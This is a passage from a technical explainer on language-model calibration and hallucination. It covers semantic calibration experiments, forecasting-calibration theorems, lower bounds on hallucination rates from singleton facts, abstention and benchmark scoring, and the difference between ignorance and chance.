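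The remaining link concerns when an adjustment is easy to learn. A model produces one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting before the answer exists. Suppose its answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30%. It begins with "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Sydney" 10% and "It's" 60%, and two thirds of the answers beginning with "It's" go on to name Canberra. Reducing Canberra's total to 60% requires these changes:

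| Next word | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra", as the first word | 30% | 26% |
| "Sydney", as the first word | 10% | 13% |
| "It's", as the first word | 60% | 61% |
| "Canberra", after "It's" | 67% | 56% |

Canberra is the right answer, so this would raise the loss on this question, but it would lower the average loss over all the questions on which the model is 70% confident and 60% accurate.

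To make the change, the network has to compute how likely each opening is to lead to Canberra. The change multiplies each token's probability by $1 + (m-1)g$ and then rescales the results, where $m$ is the factor for the top group (0.64 here) and $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in that group once the token is in place. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a network that already computes $g$ needs only a small extra circuit to represent this change, but it is again conjecture that training would find it.

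Together, the links predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated when it can tell, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. Researchers therefore don't need an answer key to predict where a model will be calibrated.

### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues predicted from this that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. They also predicted that post-training with rewards can break the calibration, because the theorem relies on the log loss, and that written-out reasoning (chain of thought) can break it too, because a model can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it.

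The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 experiments. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school maths word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for an answer in a few words or in a full sentence. For the maths problems, some prompts asked for written-out reasoning instead. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. For the other questions, another language model judged which responses agreed.

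Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a sentence. The table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on the competition maths problems. The error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.02 means a gap of about 2 percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Base, few words | Base, full sentence | Base, written-out reasoning | Post-trained, written-out reasoning |
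| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

The post-trained versions did far worse when they had to answer these problems directly, with errors of about 0.5 in one direct style and about 0.95 in the other. An error of 0.95 means, in practice, that a model gave almost the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. The format may partly explain these errors. Some of the models, especially Qwen ones, wrote out reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded maths responses that were too long for the few-word style, so the remaining answers may not be typical of these models.

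Comparing versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from different stages of training gives cleaner evidence. The base model was reasonably well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example answers, still using the log loss. A version then trained with direct preference optimisation was much worse calibrated. That method trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and its loss is not proper. OpenAI had seen a similar drop in GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. In the abstract of their 2025 version, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the drop to reinforcement learning, but in the 2026 ICLR version they attributed it more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". The Mistral comparison suggests that the loss function matters more than whether training happens during or after pretraining.

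Writing out their reasoning made base models underconfident. On the school maths problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. Its share of the answers therefore understated how likely it was to be right, as with the 101 independent voters described earlier. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

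Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly, using five Qwen2.5 base models on the school maths problems. They added a small set of extra weights to each model and trained them to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The predictions were poor when the models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, which were also the cases with high calibration errors. This supports the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

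Base models with under 1 billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although earlier studies had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with size. A small model that gets few questions right can still be calibrated if it spreads its answers widely. The results therefore show that base models tend to be appropriately confident in direct answers, not that they often answer correctly.

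Other measures of semantic uncertainty can give less favourable results. In *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026) used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of texts, and found that current models are systematically overconfident. This needn't contradict the findings on base models, because the studies measured different things. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which probability and which kind of model it refers to.

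### Calibrated towards the training text

The weakest point in the three-premise argument is the step from calibration about text to calibration about truth. In the proofs, the "outcome" is the next piece of training text, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on the text and still reproduce its myths and reporting bias. Training with log loss corrects a model's errors about the world only where they make it worse at predicting what people write.

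The experiments, however, compared the model's confidence with the answer key, and the two matched well. The five correctly solved examples in the prompts probably helped, because they made each prompt look like part of a reliable quiz.

Nakkiran and colleagues recognise that their theory is limited to questions that resemble the training text, and no model is trained only on school maths or trivia. They suppose that pretraining text is varied enough for a model to behave as though it had been trained on each dataset of such questions. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and say that miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory.

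That exception is a problem for anyone who wants to use the probabilities as credences. The theory excludes questions where much of the text is wrong, which are the ones where people most need a model to identify doubtful claims. There is also no evidence from which to compute a credence for a claim if the text has no bearing on it.

### What a network can compute, and what it learns

The premise that a large enough network can compute a credence is safer, but it depends on which credence one means. Suppose someone multiplies two very large secret primes, publishes the 600-digit product, and claims that the smaller prime ends in 7. The product determines the smaller prime, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would give the claim a credence of 0 or 1. No known method would let a network find the answer in the time it takes to output a token. The network can still give the claim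 a credence of 25%, which is calibrated over many such claims because large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often.

A network can be calibrated without working out everything that follows from its evidence, but it must be appropriately unsure about what it can't work out. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem allows for this because it compares a model only with simple adjustments of itself. A network computes each token through a fixed number of layers, and writing out its reasoning gives it more steps. The maths results show that these extra steps can make the most common answer more accurate while making its share of the answers a worse guide to that accuracy.

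A network that could compute a good credence may still not learn to do so. The log loss averages over all the training text, and most tokens don't depend on any particular doubtful claim. If one token in 100,000 depends on claims of some kind, giving those claims 70% when the right credence is 60% raises the average loss by only 0.00000023 nats per token. Better grammar and better guesses about common topics reduce the loss more, so training is much more likely to correct general overconfidence, which affects many tokens, than a mistaken credence about something obscure.

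Calibration also depends on when developers stop training. Image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident, even though they too are trained with a proper loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on text the model hasn't trained on, and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about the number of errors, so they often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise. The log loss encourages calibration on new examples only while the loss on those examples is near its minimum.

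### What an average can hide

Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so a model can be calibrated over the whole set while being overconfident or underconfident on each topic within it. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions, half of them about sport and half about medicine. It gets 90% of the sport questions right and 50% of the medical ones, or 70% overall. It is calibrated over the 1,000 questions, but underconfident about sport and overconfident about medicine.

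Changing 70% to 90% for sport and to 50% for medicine would lower the loss by about 0.10 nats per question, whereas adjusting every 70% by the same amount wouldn't lower it. Pretraining therefore favors the subject-specific correction if the network can tell the two subjects apart. Nakkiran and colleagues extended their theorem to show that a model is calibrated on each of several kinds of question exactly when no adjustment lowers its loss, including adjustments that depend on the kind of question. Their four datasets are easy to tell apart, which may be why one model could be calibrated on all of them. The model's probabilities are still averages wherever the network can't distinguish the questions it tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong.

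The definition also covers only the top answer. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 70%, calibration implies that top answers given 70% are right 70% of the time and that the alternatives together are right 30% of the time. It doesn't imply that a particular alternative given 5% is right 5% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect training to calibrate the probabilities of every answer at once, because that would require too many separate adjustments. When there are many possible answers, this fuller calibration is impractical even to measure.

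This restriction matters for whether a model can represent a claim as unlikely, because a low probability for a specific claim will often belong to an answer other than the top one. Turning the claim into a true-or-false question avoids this problem, because with only two answers, a low probability for "True" means a high probability for "False". The theorem applies to such questions as it does to any others.

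The experiments also sample too few responses to test very small probabilities. An answer with a true probability of 0.1% has only about a 5% chance of appearing at all in 50 responses. The experiments can therefore show that a model's 70% is about right, but not whether the model distinguishes a claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true from one with a one-in-a-million chance.

### Sequences that defeat a forecasting rule

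Statisticians studied the limits of calibration long before language models existed. Dawid considered a weather forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent if their forecasts obey the laws of probability, which means that no set of bets at their own odds is certain to lose them money. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain, in advance, of being well calibrated in the long run.

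This creates a problem when the forecasts turn out badly. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and that over many days 80% of the maximums are above it. The forecaster assigns almost no probability to such a record, however long it gets. Correcting future forecasts in light of the record would be sensible but incoherent. The forecaster's certainty is not evidence of skill either. In a comment published with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane noted that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is also coherent.

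Dawid also described a case in which the certainty is justified. If the forecaster's hypotheses include the process that produces the weather, the forecasts approach the true probabilities under mild conditions. Suppose the forecaster assumes that rain has the same unknown chance every day, and starts by treating all values of that chance as equally likely. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, the next forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which is about 30% after 30 rainy days out of 100. If rain tends to follow rain, these forecasts can still look calibrated over the whole year, but they are too low on days that follow a wet one.

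Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985) ruled it out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. For any fixed rule that turns the record so far into a forecast, the weather could follow a process in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, the chance of rain might be 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%. Among the days with any given forecast, the proportion of rainy days then approaches a number other than the forecast. In a simpler version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

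Foster and Vohra (1998) solved this problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* by letting the forecaster choose at random. The weather can depend on the forecaster's method, but not on the result of the random choice. The forecaster can keep a record for every possible forecast. Suppose it has rained on more than 50% of the days with a forecast of 50%, and on fewer than 51% of the days with a forecast of 51%. The forecaster then picks one of these two forecasts at random, with odds that depend on the size of each error. If it rains, the error grows if the forecast was 50% and shrinks if it was 51%. A dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the errors can't build up, whatever the weather. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can bring the forecasts and the actual frequencies as close together as desired, for any sequence of weather.

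Oakes's argument still applies to a language model that samples its answers at random, because a program picks each token using probabilities that are a fixed function of the text so far. So for any trained model, there is some sequence of questions on which it is badly calibrated.

This is less of a problem in practice, because Oakes's argument requires outcomes that depend on the forecasts, and people wrote the training text before the model existed. Dawid thought his dilemma was harmless for statistical systems that people build, since they can modify or discard a system when its predictions go wrong. However, test writers sometimes create a similar dependence by choosing questions based on a model's answers. If they keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, the model will be right 0% of the time at every level of confidence, even if it was perfectly calibrated on the full set.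 SimpleQA contains questions selected to be hard for certain OpenAI models, so a poor calibration score for those models on it would partly reflect the selection.

Foster and Vohra's result also shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. A low log loss requires more than calibration. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), wet and dry days alternate, and a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated. That forecast has a log loss of 0.69 nats a day, while one that follows the pattern has a log loss of zero.

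## The view that a calibrated text generator must state falsehoods

A base model that is well calibrated on its training text can still state falsehoods when it generates text. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that it must do so for some kinds of fact, even if the training text contains no errors. In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact.

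The problem comes from using the same probabilities to predict text and to write it. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People post such things, so a good predictor should give such sentences a realistic share of its probability. That helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the model writes such a sentence from scratch, it produces a plausible combination of person, dish, place and day that is almost certainly false.

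The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. It doesn't cover facts that follow from a rule. For example, a model that has learned to compare numbers can work out that 17 is less than 124,398 even if nobody has ever written that down.

### Facts that appear only once

How often a calibrated model hallucinates depends on how much new text would consist of facts missing from its training data. In 1953, I. J. Good published Alan Turing's method for estimating this from the training data alone. The estimate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

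To see why this works, suppose someone collects 1,001 statements at random and sets one aside. Its fact is new if none of the other 1,000 statements contains it, meaning it appears only once among the 1,001. Each statement was equally likely to be set aside, so the chance that the fact is new equals the expected share of statements whose fact appears only once. In a collection this large, adding or removing one statement barely changes that share.

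Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, and later work calls it the singleton rate. It is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose 1,000 training examples state birthdays, with 200 about people who appear only once and 800 about 50 celebrities. The singleton rate is 20%, although 200 of the 250 people, or 80%, appear only once.

A calibrated model devotes about as much of its output to new statements as people do. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false possibilities far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all its new statements are false. Kalai and Vempala's bound makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

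$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3\rho}{\epsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\epsilon)}{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the probability that the model generates a hallucination, $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The ratio of true statements to false ones is at most $\rho$. The term $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ measures miscalibration. It is zero if the statements that the model generates with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in real text.

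For $\epsilon$ = 1%, the third term is 300 times $\rho$. If there are a million false lunch reports for every true one, the term is only 0.0003. But there are only 364 false birthdays for every true one, so the term is 0.82 and the bound is useless for birthdays at that level of confidence.

### From checking answers to generating them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proved a version that does apply to birthdays. It also allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know", which the first paper left out.

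Their proof relates generating an answer to checking one. Any language model can serve as a checker that accepts a proposed answer to a question if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this checker on examples. Half are questions with valid answers, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are questions with randomly chosen wrong answers.

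Let $K$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $k$ the largest number of valid ones. For birthdays, $K$ is 364 and $k$ is 2, because "I don't know" also counts as valid. The checker accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above $1/K$. For any model, and any training text without errors,

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{k}{K} - \delta$$

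- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a wrong answer to a random question.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test examples that the checker gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $\delta$ is $|\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of answers that the checker accepts, $\hat{p}(T)$ is how often the model generates an answer in that set, and $p(T)$ is how often one occurs in the text.

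The proof deals separately with wrong answers that the checker accepts and valid answers that it rejects. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the model generates that answer with probability above $1/K$ when asked the question. The same answer makes up at most $1/(2K)$ of the test examples for that question, because wrong answers make up half the test and each question has at least $K$ of them. So these errors are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

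Suppose the checker rejects valid answers that make up a share $u$ of the text, and therefore $u/2$ of the test. The model generates rejected answers with probability at least $u - \delta$, by the definition of $\delta$. Valid answers account for at most $k/K$ of this probability, because each question has at most $k$ valid answers and the model gives each rejected one a probability of $1/K$ or less. The rest, at least $u - \delta - k/K$, is the probability of errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

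The quantity $\delta$ is a very weak measure of calibration because it compares only two totals at one threshold. A model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible answer has a $\delta$ of zero, even if it has learned nothing. Training on the log loss tends to keep $\delta$ small, along with other calibration errors that a simple adjustment could remove.

### The birthday example

Suppose 20% of training examples state a birthday that appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new examples will state a birthday that is not in the training text. No checker can do better than a coin toss on these, because half the test examples are right, half are wrong, and nothing in the training text distinguishes them. The checker is therefore wrong on at least about 10% of the whole test. Doubling this gives an error rate of about 20% for a calibrated generator.

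The exact theorem assumes that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. For training on $N$ examples with a singleton rate of $\text{sr}$, it states that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With a billion examples and a $\delta$ of zero, the minimum error rate in the birthday example is 18.9%. With only a million examples, the third term is much larger and the minimum falls to 7.7%.

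Kalai and colleagues also proved that an efficient algorithm can be calibrated in this sense and have an error rate of at most

$$\text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{K' + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $K'$ is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has. For a billion examples, this comes to 20.0%, so no general theorem could set a minimum much higher than the singleton rate.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. If half of the examples about obscure people contain a date and half contain "I don't know", a calibrated model will give a date half the time, and that date will nearly always be wrong for people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. More text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a long tail of rare items, a constant fraction of the items appears only once, no matter how large the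 collection gets.

Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound doesn't require any errors. Models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, since authors and libraries list them in many places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

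They have a separate theorem for errors caused by poor models. If each question has one right answer among at least $C$ options, and no abstention is possible, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error rate of any checker that one could build from that type of model. Calibration no longer matters. Their example is a trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities for both. If it favours "her" 60% of the time, it is wrong in 40% of the sentences about women and 60% of those about men. Whatever probability it chooses, the average is 50%.

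### When the text contains clues

The bound for arbitrary facts assumes that the training text contains no clues about facts it doesn't state, but it often does. If an article mentions that someone is a Leo, only about 31 birthdays are possible, though a random guess among those is still wrong 97% of the time. If the text gives the birthday of the person's twin, the answer is nearly certain.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that the assumption leaves almost no probability for true statements missing from the training text, so under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions no model could discover anything. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of candidate statements that each have a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, given the training text. When a model generates statements from the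 frontier, the expected ratio of true ones to false ones lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model would be expected to state one falsehood per discovery. If every candidate has a 90% chance, it would be expected to state one per nine discoveries.

Clues therefore help a generator make more accurate new statements, but it will still state some falsehoods as long as it samples from claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

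### Experiments with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts repeat in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, each a fact from the film database IMDb consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

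The direction of the trend fits the theory, but the slope is only half of what the bound requires of a perfectly calibrated model. The models became less calibrated as the monofact rate rose, which the bound allows for. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check whether it held. Some of the trend may also have a simpler explanation. A bigram model uses only the previous item, so it can start with one film and continue with the genre and year of another by the same director. It has fewer chances to make this mistake when there are fewer distinct facts.

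They then fine-tuned four transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. The monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again went with fewer hallucinations.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models. They trained T5-Small normally for the first two thirds of training, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. At a monofact rate of about 28%, this reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%, while the model's accuracy at completing prompts about the biographies stayed about the same. The same late repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, but those models improved by 8–10% when the repetition came at the start of training.

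The mixed results are compatible with the theorem, which implies that a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors, but not that it will. They are less encouraging for miscalibration as a practical remedy, since most chatbots are built more like GPT-2 than like T5. All four models are also tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal, so a replication by people less connected to the theory would be useful.

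### A limit on answers, not on doubt

Suppose 80% of the questions a model is asked are about birthdays it has memorised, and 20% are about birthdays its training text never gave. Every birthday question in that text comes with the right date. The table compares four ways of answering.

| How the model answers | False answers | $\delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives known birthdays, and samples evenly from 365 dates for the rest | 19.9% | 0% |
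| Gives known birthdays, and always outputs one guessed date for each of the rest | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Gives known birthdays, and says "I don't know" for the rest | 0% | 20% |
| Samples evenly from 365 dates for everybody | 99.7% | 0% |

The model in the first row has no information about the unknown birthdays, and it represents that ignorance exactly by giving each date a probability of 1 in 365. Its log loss on those questions is $\ln 365$, or about 5.9 nats, and no predictor with the same information can have a lower expected loss. Yet when a program samples one of those dates as the answer, the answer has a 364 in 365 chance of being false.

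The falsehood arises when the program picks a date and prints it as an answer. A person forced to name a stranger's birthday will nearly always be wrong too, even though they know they are guessing. So the theorem limits how accurate a calibrated generator's answers can be, but not how well the model can represent doubt. Kalai and Vempala expect even an ideal "super-intelligent" model to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately.

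A low log loss doesn't strictly require a model to hallucinate either. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its log loss per document is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, higher than the ordinary model's, which is a small increase for a long document whose total loss might be 2,000 nats. But the model is badly miscalibrated, because people hardly ever write a document consisting of "yay", and further training on the log loss would soon correct this.

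### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They measure calibration with $\delta$, which compares how often the model generates certain answers with how often they occur in the training text, so a model that is poorly calibrated in this sense need not have unreliable confidence. The model that says "I don't know" about unknown birthdays has a $\delta$ of 20% because the training text always gives a date.

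A model that abstains could still have perfectly calibrated confidence, because abstaining changes what it writes but need not change its credences. If asked how likely a stranger is to have been born on 3 May, it could answer "1 in 365".

Semantic calibration, which Nakkiran and colleagues measured, mixes the two because it treats how often a model gives an answer as its confidence in that answer. If a model says "I don't know" 100 times out of 100, its semantic confidence in that response is 100%, but the response never matches the answer key. A model that learns to abstain will therefore look badly overconfident unless the researchers handle abstentions separately.

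Kalai and Vempala cite the drop in GPT-4's calibration after post-training as consistent with their theory. This is weak support, as they partly acknowledge, because the test was multiple choice and measured a different kind of calibration. Learning to abstain can't directly explain a change in how a model divides its probability among four answer choices.

Calibrated confidence doesn't prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer wrongly every time, report 0% confidence in each answer, and have no calibration error. Conversely, a model that was always right but always reported 0% confidence would never hallucinate and would have the largest possible calibration error.

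### Answering only when confident enough

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the theorem, Vempala notes that a model could avoid hallucinating by always saying "I don't know", and that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. But a model that always abstains is useless, and a better one would answer when its confidence exceeds some threshold.

Suppose a model has calibrated confidence in its answers to 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident on 600 of them, 60% confident on 200, and can only guess a stranger's birthday on the other 200. If it answers everything, it makes about 309 errors. If it answers only when it is more than 75% confident, it makes 30 errors and gives up about 121 right answers.

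This only works if the model tends to be more confident on questions it would get right than on those it would get wrong. A model that assigned 69% confidence, its overall accuracy, to all 1,000 questions would have to answer all of them or none. So to make fewer errors and still give useful answers, a model needs the graded doubt that the theorem might seem to rule out.

Developers also need a reason to train models to abstain. Most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so even a 1-in-365 guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten popular evaluations, WildBench, gives even partial credit for expressing uncertainty. If a wrong answer instead loses $L$ points, a right one scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, then answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, which is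 75% for a 3-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, and the commercial models they tested on SimpleQA abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher.

The argument about scoring is sound, but it shows only that guessing improves a model's score. It doesn't establish how many of the hallucinations in current models come from this incentive and how many come from poor estimates of what the model knows.

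### Arguments that hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, make the stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate. One argument for this comes from the theory of computation. It starts with a list of every program that could serve as a language model and an endless series of questions. The true answers are chosen so that the answer to the first question differs from the first program's answer, the answer to the second differs from the first two programs' answers, and so on. Every program on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions. This resembles Oakes's argument about forecasting, in which the weather depends on the forecast.

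The argument works only if the programs have to answer. When a program outputs "I don't know", the true answer differs from its output, but the program hasn't stated anything false. So the argument proves only that no program can answer every question correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, gives a simple counterexample to the claim that false statements are inevitable. A program could combine a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It would answer questions like "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and say "I don't know" to everything else.

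The same reply applies to questions whose answers are too hard to compute. An encrypted message has a correct decryption, but a model may have no feasible way to find it. A calibrated model trained on encrypted messages followed by their correct decryptions would make up decryptions for new messages, but a model that abstained would not have to.

However, a model that abstains to avoid errors also gives up some valid output. Kalai and colleagues summarise results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and co-authors as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database program avoids errors by producing only a small part of that range.

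A model that can't stop making errors may still make them very rarely. In one branch of this theory, an algorithm sees more and more examples of a language and has to generate new ones, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proved that for some collections of possible languages, no algorithm can succeed, but there is one whose error rate falls to zero. For example, an algorithm that erred only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would never stop making errors, but it would make only 1,000 in its first million steps. These collections must be uncountable, because an algorithm can eventually stop making errors on any countable collection, which includes every collection whose languages all have finite descriptions.

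## The view that a single probability cannot separate ignorance from chance

A calibrated model with no information about a stranger's birthday gives each date a probability of 1 in 365, and it should do the same if a user asks it to pick a date at random. Only in the first case is the model missing a fact, the stranger's actual birthday. The objection is that the probabilities are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether they reflect ignorance or chance.

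The difference between ignorance and chance doesn't matter for a single bet at fixed odds, because the probability of winning is the same either way. It matters for deciding what to do next, because only the stranger's birthday is worth looking up. It also matters for hallucination, because a date the model samples is almost certainly wrong as the stranger's birthday but acceptable as a random date.

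### Averaging over hypotheses

Ignorance and chance can produce the same number because a probability for one outcome is an average. Suppose a forecaster considers several hypotheses about a coin. Each hypothesis specifies a chance of heads, $\theta$, and the forecaster gives it a weight, $w(\theta)$. The forecaster's probability for heads is then

$$P(\text{heads}) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,\theta$$

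A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair puts all the weight on a probability of 0.5. One who knows nothing about the coin's bias might spread the weight evenly from 0 to 1. For a settled question, such as whether the Milky Way holds an even number of stars, someone with no idea puts half the weight on 1, meaning that the answer is certainly yes, and half on 0, meaning that it is certainly no. The average is 0.5 in all three cases because it depends on the centre of the weights and not on their spread.

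Checking calibration doesn't show whether a probability reflects ignorance or chance. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, point out that a calibrated predictor might output 50% because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases, since half the tosses land heads in both cases. They also cite Barber's result that, with only one observed outcome per case, it is in general impossible to tell how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones without assumptions about the process that produces the outcomes.

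### Why single outcomes don't reward an honest report

An obvious remedy is to have the model output the weights as well as the average. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that a popular way of training models to do this doesn't work.

The examined methods score each possible value of $\theta$ against the outcome with an ordinary loss, then average the scores using the model's own weights. Suppose a coin has landed heads six times in ten tosses. Ten tosses are weak evidence of the coin's bias, so a model that represents its uncertainty accurately would still spread its weight across many values. The table compares a model that puts all its weight on 0.6 with one that splits it evenly between 0.4 and 0.8.

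| Outcome | Log loss with all the weight on 0.6 | Log loss with the weight split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Tails | 0.92 | 1.06 |

The log loss and the Brier score are both convex, so the average of the losses for several predictions is never lower than the loss for their average. Whichever way the coin lands, the training loss is therefore lower for a model that puts all its probability on one value for the coin's bias than for a model that spreads it over several values with the same average. This is true however few tosses the model has data from.

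Bengs and colleagues set two modest requirements for a loss. The model's reported uncertainty should tend to shrink as tosses accumulate, and all the weight should eventually settle on the true chance of heads. They proved that the averaged loss fails. Some methods add a penalty for departing from an even spread of weight, whose strength developers choose. The model still reports certainty from the start if the penalty is too weak, and never becomes certain, however much data it gets, if the penalty is too strong. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs might not rule out a range of strengths in between.

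Their simulations suggest that no single strength in such a range would be right in every case. They measured the spread of the weights in bits, from 0 for full certainty to 9.97 for an even spread. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the reported spread ranged from 0 to 6.5 bits, depending on the penalty's strength. At a strength of 0.5 it was 4.37 bits, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a forecaster who starts with even weights. For a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, the same strength gave 4.36 bits, but Bayes' rule gives only about 3.2. Developers would need to know the coin's bias to choose the right penalty.

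These results cover losses that score each outcome separately. They leave open whether some other kind of training could reward an honest report.

### What a second answer reveals

One can recover the spread by asking about two outcomes together. The probability that the same coin lands heads twice is the average of $\theta^2$, which is the square of the average plus the variance of the weights:

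$$P(\text{two heads}) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,\theta^2 = P(\text{heads})^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

For the question about the stars, imagine asking two sources that are always right, and count "yes" as heads.

| Case | Heads on the first try | Heads again after one head | Heads both times | Same result both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coin known to be fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
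| A coin of unknown bias, all biases equally likely | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A settled question with an unknown answer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A language model predicts sequences, so it can express all of this without outputting any weights. Its probability for "heads" after "The first toss landed heads. The second toss landed" corresponds to the third column.

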